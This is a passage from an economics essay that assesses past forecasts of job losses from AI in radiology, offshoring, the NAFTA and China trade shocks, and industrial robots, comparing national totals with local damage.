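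A tool like that affects only part of a radiologist's working day. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss difficult cases, talk to patients and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Smith argues that the people who build AI models do not know what radiologists do. Forecasters made the same mistake about truck drivers.

Checking the software's work also uses up some of the time it saves. Wu points out that doctors cannot safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A radiologist who must look at every scan to catch a few errors saves much less time than one who can leave the routine scans to software.

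Liability and regulation help keep the radiologist in that role. Regulators approve medical software for particular uses, so a hospital can't take software approved to highlight suspicious spots for a doctor and use it to send out reports that no doctor has seen. If software working alone missed a tumor, the patient could sue the hospital or the manufacturer. These barriers slow adoption (*d*) without changing what the software can do. Nobody has measured how much of radiologists' employment depends on these barriers, but a change in the law could remove them much faster than engineers could build a machine that does biopsies.

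In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that his forecast had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about timing but right about the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as now expecting AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". That is a fair description of the technology, but radiologist employment has so far grown, while his advice implied it would shrink. Greater efficiency would reduce the number of radiologists only if efficiency grew faster than the number of scans.

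### How growth ended in textiles, steel and cars

Employment in an automating industry can grow for generations and then fall. American cotton mills raised output per worker nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so employment more than tripled. The industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, the number of steel production workers fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

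Bessen's 2018 paper explains the reversal by a change in elasticity. When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for the uses they valued most, such as a first set of clothes. As it became cheaper they bought more clothes, and then curtains. Eventually they had nearly all the cloth they wanted, and a further fall in price sold little more. Bessen fitted a demand curve of this kind to three industries. The last column applies the formula for the change in employment, with s = 1 because labor is the only cost in Bessen's model:

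| Industry | Year | Elasticity | Effect of 1% higher productivity on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1810 | 2.13 | +1.13% |
| Cotton | 1995 | 0.02 | −0.98% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +2.49% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −0.84% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +5.77% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −0.85% |

The exact elasticities depend on the shape Bessen assumed for the curve. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bessen chose the curve after seeing the data, and two series that both rise for a century are easy to match. Imports also caused some of the later job losses. But the basic pattern, in which employment in all three industries rose for decades during rapid automation and then fell, does not depend on the model.

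*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017), an earlier version of the work, tested the idea on computers. From 1984 to 2007, greater computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing, where Bessen expected demand to be nearly satisfied, and with a weak increase in jobs elsewhere. The result supports the theory, although the data end just before teller employment began to fall.

Early job growth is therefore good evidence about employment over the next few years but poor evidence about the next few decades. Growth can end because customers have enough of the product, as with cloth, or because they find another way to get it, as with banking. Neither cause necessarily appears in employment figures beforehand. Rising employment among a company's AI-assisted staff shows that demand is keeping up for now, as it was at banks in 2007.

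The period of job growth could be much shorter with AI than it was with looms. In Bessen's model, demand becomes less elastic as the product gets cheaper relative to incomes, regardless of how long that takes. Output per worker in cotton grew by about 3 percent a year for most of the 19th century, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. If AI raised output per worker in some service by 30 percent a year, output per worker would double in less than three years.

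Bessen limited the 2018 analysis to the following 10 or 20 years because, after that, demand for services might be saturated and AI might be able to do whole jobs. Someone who starts medical school in 2027 and goes into radiology will finish training in about 2036 and may want to work until the 2060s. The American College of Radiology projects that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26 percent over 30 years. That doesn't show that hospitals will still need them all, and the hiring of the past decade is only weak evidence that they will.

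## Offshoring of office work and the rise of Chinese imports

Ten years before Hinton's advice about radiologists, *Offshoring* (Blinder, 2006), an essay in Foreign Affairs, warned that their work was beginning to move abroad, putting their jobs at risk from doctors in India. The warning drew attention because Alan Blinder was a Princeton economist and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. A year later he cited research showing that regulation severely restricted the practice. Technology was not the obstacle, and AI in radiology has since faced non-technical obstacles too.

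Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether or not it stays within the same company. In the 2000s Americans argued loudly about the offshoring of office jobs, but the losses were hard to find in employment figures. Over the same years, imports from China eliminated factory jobs on a scale that official forecasts gave little indication of.

### Blinder's index

Blinder divided services into personal ones, which need face-to-face contact or a particular place, and impersonal ones, which a worker can deliver electronically with little loss of quality. Personal services include driving a taxi and flying an airliner, and impersonal ones include typing and analyzing investments, so more education did not protect a worker's job from moving abroad. When Blinder later scored occupations by how easily their work could be offshored, the scores had almost no correlation with education (0.08)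 or wages (0.01).

The 2006 essay estimated from broad industries that 28 to 42 million service jobs would become vulnerable, two to three times the number of manufacturing jobs. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) counted by occupation instead. He and a research assistant read the task descriptions in O*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne used six years later, and sorted 817 occupations by asking three questions. Must the worker be at a specific place in the United States? If not, must the worker be near the rest of the work unit? If so, must the whole unit stay in the country?

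| Score | Where the work can be done | Examples | US jobs, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76–100 | Almost anywhere | Data entry keyers, programmers, telemarketers | 8.2 million |
| 51–75 | Abroad, if the whole unit moves | Most factory workers, accountants | 20.7 million |
| 26–50 | Only in a unit based in the US | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
| 0–25 | Only at a specific US location | Child care workers, taxi drivers, doctors | 92.6 million |

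Blinder scored each occupation in the top three groups, giving lower scores to jobs that depended on personal contact. He then added up the jobs, starting with those that scored 100. Including every occupation that scored 51 or higher gave 28.9 million jobs, or 22 percent of the total, while lowering the cutoff to 26 gave 37.8 million, or 29 percent. He rounded this range to 30 to 40 million. The range includes factory jobs, which had been moving abroad for decades, so the number of newly threatened office workers was much smaller.

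Blinder called these jobs "potentially offshorable" and wrote, "I make no estimate of how many jobs will actually be offshored." His scores only ranked jobs by how easily they could be moved, and were not probabilities. Data entry, at 100, was easier to move than medical transcription, at 95. Like Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, his total was an estimate of what could happen to existing jobs within "a decade or two".

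Blinder made a bolder forecast in a second paper, *Offshoring* (2007). He expected a transition lasting decades in which "tens of millions of jobs are lost to offshoring", although he denied that 30 to 40 million Americans would lose their jobs. He meant gross losses and thought the eventual net loss would be about zero. Even 20 million jobs lost over 30 years would average about 670,000 a year. This is a forecast of actual job losses, but it sets no precise deadline.

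The scores were not very reliable. Blinder hired a human resources professional to rate the same occupations independently. The two agreed on whether an occupation could be offshored at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 percent, compared with about 52 percent expected by chance. For the occupations both considered offshorable, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38. An index calculated mechanically from O*NET had an even lower correlation with Blinder's, at 0.16, but it ranked telemarketers among the hardest workers to offshore, so he had good reason to prefer human judgment.

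### The economists who disagreed

The argument over outsourcing was already political. In February 2004 N. Gregory Mankiw, then President Bush's chief economic adviser, told reporters that outsourcing was "probably a plus for the economy in the long run". The Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Bush Supports Shift of Jobs Overseas", and the Republican speaker of the House publicly rebuked Mankiw. Four major newspapers referred to outsourcing more than 1,000 times that year, up from fewer than 300 in each of the previous two years.

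*The Politics and Economics of Offshore Outsourcing* (Mankiw and Swagel, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that offshoring explained little of the weak job market after the 2001 recession. In government data on mass layoffs from early 2004 to mid-2005, moves abroad accounted for 1.6 percent of the jobs lost. Those data cover only layoffs of more than 50 people that lasted over 30 days, so they leave out firms that offshore work gradually or hire abroad instead of at home. The United States also exported more business services than it imported in 2004, $75 billion compared with $41 billion. Mankiw and Swagel concluded that offshoring was modest and would remain so "in the foreseeable future".

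Mankiw (2007) replied to Blinder in *Blinder on Offshoring*, pointing out that the 30 to 40 million jobs were "equally onshorable". American accounting firms, for example, could win clients in India as well as lose them to firms there. Mankiw also thought a 30-year transition would be easier to bear than a short one, because workers could retire from shrinking occupations while young people trained for growing ones. He expected unemployment to average about the same over the next 30 years as over the previous 30. Blinder did not expect mass unemployment either. They disagreed about how many people would have to change jobs and how much it would hurt, so unemployment rates cannot show who was right.

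ITIF's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006) disputed Blinder's number, saying he had overstated the jobs likely to be offshored "probably by a factor of 10". It argued that he had counted too many jobs as tradable, assumed that too many of those would leave, and omitted new jobs from exports. The second objection partly misread him, since he had estimated how many jobs were vulnerable and ITIF treated this as a prediction that one in three would go. Blinder was astonished by ITIF's argument that most jobs not at risk in 2006 would still be safe twenty years later. He was right to doubt it, given how much video calls have improved since.

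The consulting firms had distinguished more clearly between jobs that could move and jobs that would. McKinsey Global Institute's *The emerging global labor market* estimated that people could do 11 percent of the world's service jobs remotely but expected only about 1.1 percent to go offshore by 2008, mainly because of barriers inside companies. Forrester, a research firm, forecast that 3.4 million American service jobs would move offshore by 2015. Blinder had called its earlier figure of 3.3 million low. Nobody can properly score Forrester's forecast because the government never kept a reliable count of offshored jobs.

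### What happened to the offshorable jobs

An early but weak test favored the critics. The Cato Institute's *Offshore Miscalculations* compared employment in 2002 and 2005 in the 22 large occupations for which Blinder had published scores in his main text. Employment grew in 18 of them and rose 7.7 percent across the group. However, the comparison covered only three years of economic recovery, while the forecast was for the next two decades, and one of the 2002 figures was an estimate.

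*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) covered a longer period and many more jobs. Adam Ozimek matched Blinder's scores to Census Bureau employment data for 414 occupations and looked at growth over roughly the decade after 2007. The most offshorable jobs grew neither faster nor slower than the least offshorable. He found no statistically significant relationship between offshorability and job growth in any version of the test, including one that gave large occupations more weight and one that left out those Blinder had not scored individually.

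Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, which runs an online marketplace for remote freelancers and so had an interest in telling Americans that remote work was good for them. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's evidence from Upwork's own customers and surveys, which supports its claim that Americans can compete with foreign freelancers. The main test is less of a concern because anyone can repeat it with Blinder's published scores and public data.

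The test has other limits. Blinder's scores are so noisy that it could easily miss a modest effect. Demand for computing work was also growing quickly, so an occupation could have lost many jobs to India and still expanded. Ozimek also didn't test pay, the only place where Blinder had found a possible effect. In 2004, workers in the most offshorable jobs earned about 13 percent less than others with similar education, though Blinder found it hard to believe that the threat of offshoring alone had lowered their pay so early. But if tens of millions of jobs had been moving abroad, some effect should have been visible in ten years of employment growth data.

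Blinder found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth projections for 2004–14 had almost no correlation with his scores, and suggested that the Bureau might be too optimistic about offshorable occupations. Ozimek's evidence suggests the Bureau was right not to lower its projections for all of them.

Blinder told the New York Times in 2019 that he had "missed the boat" with the forecast (reprinted in Governing, 2019). He had thought the gap in labor costs would push work to India "rather than to South Dakota". His own paper had mentioned South Dakota as a possible destination, in an example in which Citibank sent back-office work either to a company there (outsourcing) or to one in South Korea (offshoring).

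Ozimek's data partly support this explanation. The share of people working from home rose most in the occupations with the highest offshorability scores, which suggests that Blinder had correctly identified which work people could do remotely. But the national share rose only from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017. Even counting people who sometimes worked remotely, most offshorable jobs probably stayed in ordinary offices. Employers may also have found the savings smaller than the wage gap implied. The Congressional Research Service (2012) listed reasons why firms brought work back, including poor service and rising foreign wages.

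Blinder was fairly accurate about the share of work that could move (*a* in the employment formula) but did badly on the share that did move (*d*). Ozimek's data end before the pandemic, when many more employers learned to manage people they never met. The 2010s are weaker evidence about firms that now work that way, and Blinder's "decade or two" runs until 2027.

### The office jobs that did disappear

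Some occupations in the top group of Blinder's list, including programmers, telemarketers and ticket agents, had steep job losses after 2008 that the Bureau failed to project. His warning matched what happened to these workers better than the average result for 414 occupations did.

Much of this decline had begun before Blinder wrote. Mankiw and Swagel cite an estimate by the economist Catherine Mann that the United States lost about 125,000 programming jobs between 1999 and 2003. Telemarketing, data entry and other routine service occupations lost over 500,000 jobs, about a third of the total. Offshoring was one of several causes. Mankiw and Swagel also cite research that found lower-level programming jobs had gone to India, but telemarketers and ticket agents also lost work for reasons unrelated to offshoring.

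Software engineering was already growing faster than programming was shrinking, with 425,000 more engineers and analysts in 2003 than in 1999. Programmers who did only routine coding had good reason to worry, but a student who avoided computing because programmers scored 100 would have missed one of the better careers of the next fifteen years.

### What trade agreements were supposed to do

During the 1992 presidential campaign, the businessman Ross Perot said the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) would cause a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went to Mexico. President Clinton said the agreement would create 200,000 American jobs in two years and a million in five, according to Conversable Economist's *NAFTA Turns 20* (2014).

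The economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott predicted a gain of 170,000 jobs from NAFTA. Citizens Trade Campaign's *Pro-Nafta Forecasts Have Failed Spectacularly* (2011) quotes their reasoning that the United States would have a trade surplus with Mexico of $7 to $9 billion a year by 1995. Mexico's currency collapsed at the end of 1994, and in 1995 the United States had a goods deficit of about $16 billion instead. The job forecast failed because the surplus it depended on did not occur.

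Perot's forecast was no more accurate for the country as a whole. Unemployment fell below 4 percent by late 2000, and manufacturing employment held steady through the late 1990s. The historian Douglas Irwin concludes that NAFTA sped up the decline of the clothing industry but had no major effect on net employment (quoted by DBx 2019 on the blog Cafe Hayek).

Estimates of the jobs lost still vary widely. Economic Policy Institute's *Brad Delong's Case for NAFTA* compares the economist Brad DeLong's figure of under 350,000 with Jeff Faux's estimate of 700,000, and sides with Faux. Coalition for Prosperous America's *Why Economic Forecasts of the Effects of Trade Action Are Consistently Wrong*, published by a group critical of free trade, uses a figure of about a million. A million jobs is less than 1 percent of US employment, and the strong economy of the 1990s created far more than that.

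National totals were also a poor measure of who was hurt. In *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (2016), Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren compared industries and places and found that wages grew much more slowly for blue-collar workers in the places most exposed to Mexican competition, including those in service jobs that did not compete with imports. When a town's clothing factory closes, a waiter there has fewer customers and more people applying for the same job.

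The official analysis of China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) also emphasized totals. The US International Trade Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) used a model of the whole economy to compare the actual economy with one in which China had cut its tariffs. According to the Economic Policy Institute, which opposed the deal, the assessment projected that US exports to China would rise by 10.1 percent. The institute pointed out that the same analysis implied a larger trade deficit. The commission mostly could not quantify China's other trade barriers.

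This analysis was careful but considered only tariff cuts. When China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, the agreement required large cuts in Chinese tariffs but hardly any in American ones, so a model of tariff cuts would emphasize American exports. But Congress also gave up its annual vote on whether to keep charging China the normal low tariffs. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), found larger job losses in industries where tariffs could have risen most if Congress had voted no. Once that threat was gone, companies could more safely move production to China or sign long contracts with Chinese suppliers.

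In February 2000 the Economic Policy Institute (2000) warned that growing deficits with China would "severely depress employment in manufacturing". It did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or when, and it calculated past losses by converting the trade deficit into jobs, a method many economists reject. Its warning was right about the direction and the sector, which made it more informative than the commission's forecast of exports.

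### The China shock

US manufacturing employment fell from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010. Two recessions and automation contributed, so the total decline does not measure the effect of imports. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tried to isolate that effect in *The China Syndrome* (2013) by comparing 722 local labor markets across the mainland United States.

Autor and colleagues first measured how many people in each area worked in industries where Chinese imports were growing. A furniture town was heavily exposed, for example, while a town that made aircraft parts was not. Imports might also have risen because American factories were failing for other reasons, so they used the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries, which should reflect China's rising capacity rather than problems particular to American firms.

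For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. By a cautious estimate, Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. In areas exposed to this competition, unemployment rose, wages fell, and more people received disability and other benefits.

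In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that direct competition from Chinese imports eliminated about 560,000 US manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011. Including losses at suppliers and other local businesses raised the total to between 2.0 and 2.4 million. The larger figure depends on more assumptions, because it requires estimating how the loss of a factory affects firms that sell to it or to its workers.

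Economists had expected displaced workers to move to other industries or places, but few did. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor and colleagues found lower employment rates and incomes in exposed areas as late as 2019, although the growth in Chinese competition had leveled off around 2010. About 86 percent of the loss in manufacturing employment translated into a lower overall employment rate, so other local industries absorbed very little of it. The damage was worst in places with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries.

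*Places versus People* (2025), by the same three economists with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, followed individual workers through government records. Employment in exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, mainly because young adults and immigrants took new jobs in health care, education, shops and restaurants. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs. An area could therefore regain the jobs it had lost while people laid off there in 2003 were still earning less.

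### Disputes about the size of the loss

The main weakness of this research is that comparing places reveals only the differences between them. Suppose Chinese imports cut employment by 5 percent in one town and, by making goods cheaper, raised it by 1 percent in another. The comparison would show a gap of 6 percentage points, but not how much of it was a loss and how much a gain. Estimating a national total therefore requires assuming what happened in the least exposed places.

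Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro built a model of the whole economy to avoid this problem. In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), they attributed 550,000 of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007, or 16 percent of the decline, to China, and found that the United States as a whole gained. In *US Exports and Employment* (2019), Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found that growth in American exports to all countries largely offset the jobs lost to Chinese imports from 1991 to 2007. Some of those exports would have grown without trade with China, so this finding is better evidence of the effect of trade overall than of the effect of trade with China.

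In *Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets* (2018), Zhi Wang and colleagues counted the benefits to American firms that bought cheaper Chinese parts and materials, and concluded that trade with China raised total employment, mostly outside manufacturing. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *The China Shock Revisited* (2024) that about 40 percent of the manufacturing job losses came from workplaces that stayed open but switched to activities such as research, management or wholesaling. Official statistics record such a switch as a loss of factory jobs even if some of the staff remain.

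These criticisms make the figure of 2.0 to 2.4 million quite uncertain as an estimate of net national job loss, and the true net effect could be close to zero. They cast much less doubt on the local damage. Bloom and colleagues found that new service jobs appeared mostly in well-educated areas, such as the West Coast and large cities, while much of the Midwest and South gained few.

### Why the forecasts missed local damage

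A forecast of national employment can be accurate and still miss severe local job losses. In a hypothetical country of 100 towns with 10,000 jobs each, imports remove 1,000 jobs in each of five towns, while cheaper goods and new exports add 60 in each of the other 95. National employment rises by 700 jobs, or 0.07 percent, but the five towns each lose a tenth of their jobs. People there are better off only if they can move or retrain, and economists often assumed in their models that they would, given time. Blinder complained in 2007 that trade theory had "little or nothing to say" about unemployment or transitions.

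Economists on both sides of the offshoring debate also judged job losses against normal labor market turnover. Blinder noted that Forrester's 300,000 jobs a year looked small beside the more than 500,000 that Americans lost in an average week, and Mankiw and Swagel made a similar comparison. By this standard the China shock was trivial. Even 2.4 million jobs over twelve years is 200,000 a year, which is less than half a week's normal losses and two-thirds of the annual rate Forrester forecast for services.

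Workers recover more easily from normal turnover because most can find a similar job nearby. When the largest employer in a furniture town closes, other furniture factories are probably cutting jobs too, and local shops lose customers at the same time. Offshoring office work was likely less dangerous in this respect because much of that work was in cities with many kinds of employer. The long and painful transition that Blinder feared happened mainly to factory workers, whose exposure to foreign competition he had treated as already familiar.

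## Industrial robots: national forecasts and local losses

Chinese imports did the most damage in towns that made goods such as furniture and clothing. People in car-making towns had worried since about 1980 about industrial robots, programmable arms that can weld, spray paint or move parts. American factories had only about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, so forecasters had almost no past job losses from robots to study.

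### Two forecasts from the early 1980s

For *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (1981), Ayres and Miller of Carnegie Mellon asked firms what share of the work in various factory occupations a robot could do. From 16 replies, they calculated that the robots then on sale could eventually replace about one million of the eight million US factory operatives (semi-skilled workers such as welders and machine tenders), and that robots with a crude sense of sight or touch could replace three million. They expected this to take at least twenty years, and thought it "conceivable" that robots would do almost all operative jobs by 2025. The replies varied widely, with estimates of how much of a painter's job existing robots could do ranging from 30 to 100 percent.

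Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, started with the number of robots instead. The two economists, who worked at a research institute in Michigan, looked at industry sales forecasts and the investment plans of car companies. General Motors alone intended to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. They expected US factories to have 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990. People in the industry told them that a robot replaced one worker per shift, and they assumed two shifts a day:

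50,000 to 100,000 robots × 2 workers = 100,000 to 200,000 jobs

This forecast was of gross loss, and Hunt and Hunt also expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs. More than half of these would be for engineers and technicians, so not many displaced painters could have taken them. For comparison, they calculated that ordinary productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year would remove 4.6 million manufacturing jobs by 1990 if output stayed the same.

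Hunt and Hunt were disputing much more extreme forecasts. Pat Choate had predicted that robots and foreign competition would displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, many of them by the late 1980s. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole expected up to 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Even with 150,000 robots, the highest industry forecast Hunt and Hunt found, 1.5 million technicians would have meant ten for every robot.

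The United States had roughly 40,000 robots in 1990. At two jobs per robot, they had replaced about 80,000 workers, so Hunt and Hunt's forecast was slightly too high. Choate's was far off, since the country still had 17.3 million manufacturing jobs in 2000.

Ayres and Miller's figures of one and three million jobs were estimates of exposure, with no firm deadline. By 2025, the United States had about 400,000 robots. At two jobs per robot, that is 800,000 jobs, fewer than Ayres and Miller thought the robots of 1981 could do. They had also advised young people to learn something other than welding, but more than 400,000 Americans still work as welders. Hunt and Hunt did better mainly because they based their estimate on how many robots firms were likely to buy. In the employment formula, Hunt and Hunt forecast *a* and *d* together, while Ayres and Miller mostly estimated *a*.

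Both pairs of researchers expected the job losses to be concentrated in certain areas. Hunt and Hunt predicted that robots would take 15 to 20 percent of welding jobs and 27 to 37 percent of painting jobs in the car industry. Michigan had over a third of the country's production workers in that industry but only 4 percent of production workers in other manufacturing. Ayres and Miller thought the transition "hardly catastrophic on a national scale" but did not rule out social unrest in particular places.

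Hunt and Hunt thought enough people left factory jobs voluntarily for companies to cut posts without many layoffs, so the job losses would fall on young people who could no longer get hired. Ayres and Miller doubted this because they read the official figures as showing that only 1 to 3 percent of metalworkers left their workplace each year for reasons other than layoffs. But the government published these rates by the month, and Ayres and Miller appear to have mistaken them for annual rates. Even at 1 percent a month, a factory that stopped hiring would lose about a tenth of its workers in a year without layoffs.

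### The forecast of 20 million jobs

The forecasting firm Oxford Economics made a much larger prediction, for the whole world, in *How Robots Change the World* (2019). It estimated that robots would eliminate up to 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030, or 8.5 percent of the total according to the firm's *The pandemic is accelerating the rise of the robots and changing work*. It expected the number of robots to rise from 2.25 million to as many as 20 million, with 14 million of them in China.

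According to RealClearPolicy's *Automation, Jobs and Productivity* (2019), the firm calculated that each robot had replaced about 1.6 manufacturing workers. It estimated that robots had eliminated 1.7 million jobs since 2000, including 550,000 in China and 260,000 in the United States. Annual losses would have to rise roughly twentyfold to eliminate another 20 million jobs by 2030.

The forecast's two headline numbers don't fit together well. Adding 17.75 million robots, each replacing 1.6 jobs, would displace about 28 million workers, close to the 30 million that RealClearPolicy reports for a scenario with high investment in robots. A loss of 20 million jobs would require only about 12.5 million more robots.

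Even that now looks out of reach. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that the world's stock grew by 9 percent in 2025 to 5 million. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, and the federation, an industry body, expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations keep growing at that pace in 2030, and nobody scraps a robot in the meantime, the stock will reach about 8.8 million. The job figures in this table apply Oxford Economics' own ratio of 1.6 to the robots added since its forecast:

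| | Oxford Economics' forecast for 2030 | Position in 2025 | Upper estimate for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots worldwide | Up to 20 million | 5 million | 8.8 million |
| Manufacturing jobs displaced | Up to 20 million | 4.4 million | 10.5 million |

China is even further behind the forecast. It had around 2 million robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* of spring 2026, and its factories installed another 354,000 in 2025. To reach a global total of 20 million robots by the end of 2030, factories worldwide would need to install 3 million a year, five times as many as in 2025. Better AI will make robots useful for more tasks, but robot manufacturers would have to expand production almost at once.

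Lambert (2024), in *AI and robots in 2025*, looked back at the forecast for Oxford Economics and judged its prediction of rapid adoption in manufacturing "on target". The number of robots did rise, but growth at a constant percentage rate from 2.25 million in 2019 to 20 million in 2030 would have produced about 6 million by the end of 2024. There were 4.6 million, and the gap has widened since. The job losses are harder to check because nobody counts them directly, and the figure of 1.6 jobs per robot is itself an estimate.

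### Estimating the losses in the United States

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020), the best-known attempt to measure job losses from robots, compares local labor markets, as the China shock studies did. It follows employment and wages from 1990 to 2007 in the same 722 areas, known as commuting zones.

They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they calculated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries. For each industry, they measured how many robots it had added per thousand workers, after allowing for growth in its output. They multiplied this by the share of the zone's workers who had been in that industry before robots spread, then added up the results across industries. Suppose 20 percent of a zone's workers make cars and the rest work in shops and offices. If carmakers add 30 robots per thousand workers and the other industries add none, the zone's exposure is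 0.2 × 30 = 6 robots per thousand workers.

This calculation used robot numbers from five European countries because American robot purchases can depend on conditions that also affect jobs. An American carmaker might put off buying robots because sales are poor, for example, and poor sales would also reduce local employment. The China shock studies similarly used Chinese exports to other rich countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo left Germany out because it was so far ahead of the United States in adopting robots.

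Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment and wages did worse in zones more exposed to robots. These zones had not been on a different path before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline. They also found that exposure to robots was only weakly related to exposure to Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other computer equipment. The car industry had by far the most robots, so the estimates depend heavily on a few areas, although the results were similar for other industries.

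MIT Sloan, where Acemoglu's university summarized the published estimates, reports that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If 60 percent of adults work, a thousand workers come from a population of 1,667 adults, and 0.2 percent of 1,667 is 3.3 jobs. This matches the figure of 3.3 workers per robot in ProcessOnline's *How many jobs do robots really replace?*

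The 2017 version of the study gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages. The employment range is equivalent to between 3 and 5.6 jobs per robot. HSE's *Technological Unemployment* gives the resulting total as 360,000 to 670,000 jobs from 1990 to 2007, which implies about 120,000 additional robots:

120,000 × 3 = 360,000

120,000 × 5.6 = 672,000

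The lower figure allows for trade between zones. When robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, buyers in Texas have more money to spend on other things, and some of the lost jobs reappear there. Comparing zones misses such widely shared gains, as it did with Chinese imports. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate them with a model, so the national total is less certain than the local effect. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) reports their warning that the net effect is hard to measure.

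Even the higher total is only about half of one percent of American jobs. The Russian economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov, whose work HSE describes, thinks such a loss would hardly be noticeable over 20 years in a country with more than 120 million hires and separations a year. He is right about the national unemployment rate, but the same comparison with national totals made the China shock look trivial, and it doesn't show how many jobs a single town lost.

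### Other countries and individual firms

Studies elsewhere often found no overall job loss. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth and lowered prices, with no significant effect on total employment, though less-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. This contradicts the American estimate less than it seems to, because a comparison of 17 countries could easily miss a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate.

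The evidence from Germany is a more serious challenge because Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States. *German Robots* (2017), a study of local labor markets from 1994 to 2014 by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, estimated that each robot removed two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total. Hunt and Hunt had assumed the same ratio. But new service jobs made up for the loss, and total employment in areas exposed to robots did not fall.

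In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), the same researchers found that robots had not made existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Many stayed with their employer and switched occupations. Manufacturing jobs declined entirely because employers hired fewer young people. Hunt and Hunt had predicted this in 1983, though for the United States, where The Century Foundation found losses among young, less-educated workers in the Midwest after 2009, while the recovery from the recession made overall employment look healthy.

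It is unclear why Germany offset its job losses and the United States apparently did not. German unions and works councils may have accepted lower pay in return for job security. Germany also exports many of the cars its robots help make, so foreign customers provided some of the extra demand.

Firms that buy robots usually grow. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Output at firms that adopted robots rose by 20 to 25 percent within four years, and the number of jobs rose by about 10 percent. Growing firms are more likely to buy robots, so the researchers tried to allow for this by comparing firms that had been similar before any of them adopted robots. They also found substantial job losses at firms that did not adopt robots.

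*Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge, suggests why. Of 55,390 French manufacturers, only 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these firms had a fifth of all manufacturing jobs. Hours worked at adopting firms rose by about 11 percent, but losses at their competitors outweighed these gains. When the share of an industry's employment at firms with robots rose by 20 percentage points, employment in the industry fell by about 3 percent.

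### How all the results can be true

Wolters distinguishes the displacement effect, in which machines take over jobs, from the productivity effect, in which cheaper production creates jobs. The two effects can occur at different firms and in different places.

Suppose two factories, each with 1,000 workers, make car doors. The first installs robots, cuts its prices and wins so many customers that it grows to 1,100 workers. The second loses customers to the first and shrinks to 800. Cheaper doors make cars cheaper, and drivers spend the savings on restaurant meals and haircuts, which creates 100 jobs around the country.

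| Where a researcher looks | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| The factory with robots | +100 |
| The factory without robots | −200 |
| The door industry | −100 |
| The whole country | 0 |

A study of firms would find that robots go with growth, while a study of industries would find that they destroy jobs. A study of towns would find serious damage in the second factory's town, which doesn't have the robots. The firm and industry results differ because *g* in the employment formula includes customers the first factory takes from the second, but for the industry as a whole it includes only additional sales.

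The example shows how the findings could fit together, but the net change in national employment need not be zero. If drivers' savings create only 30 jobs, the country loses 70. The French evidence shows that automation can reduce employment in an industry even when a company that automates is growing, and the German evidence shows that an industry can lose jobs without total employment falling.

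### Small totals and large local losses

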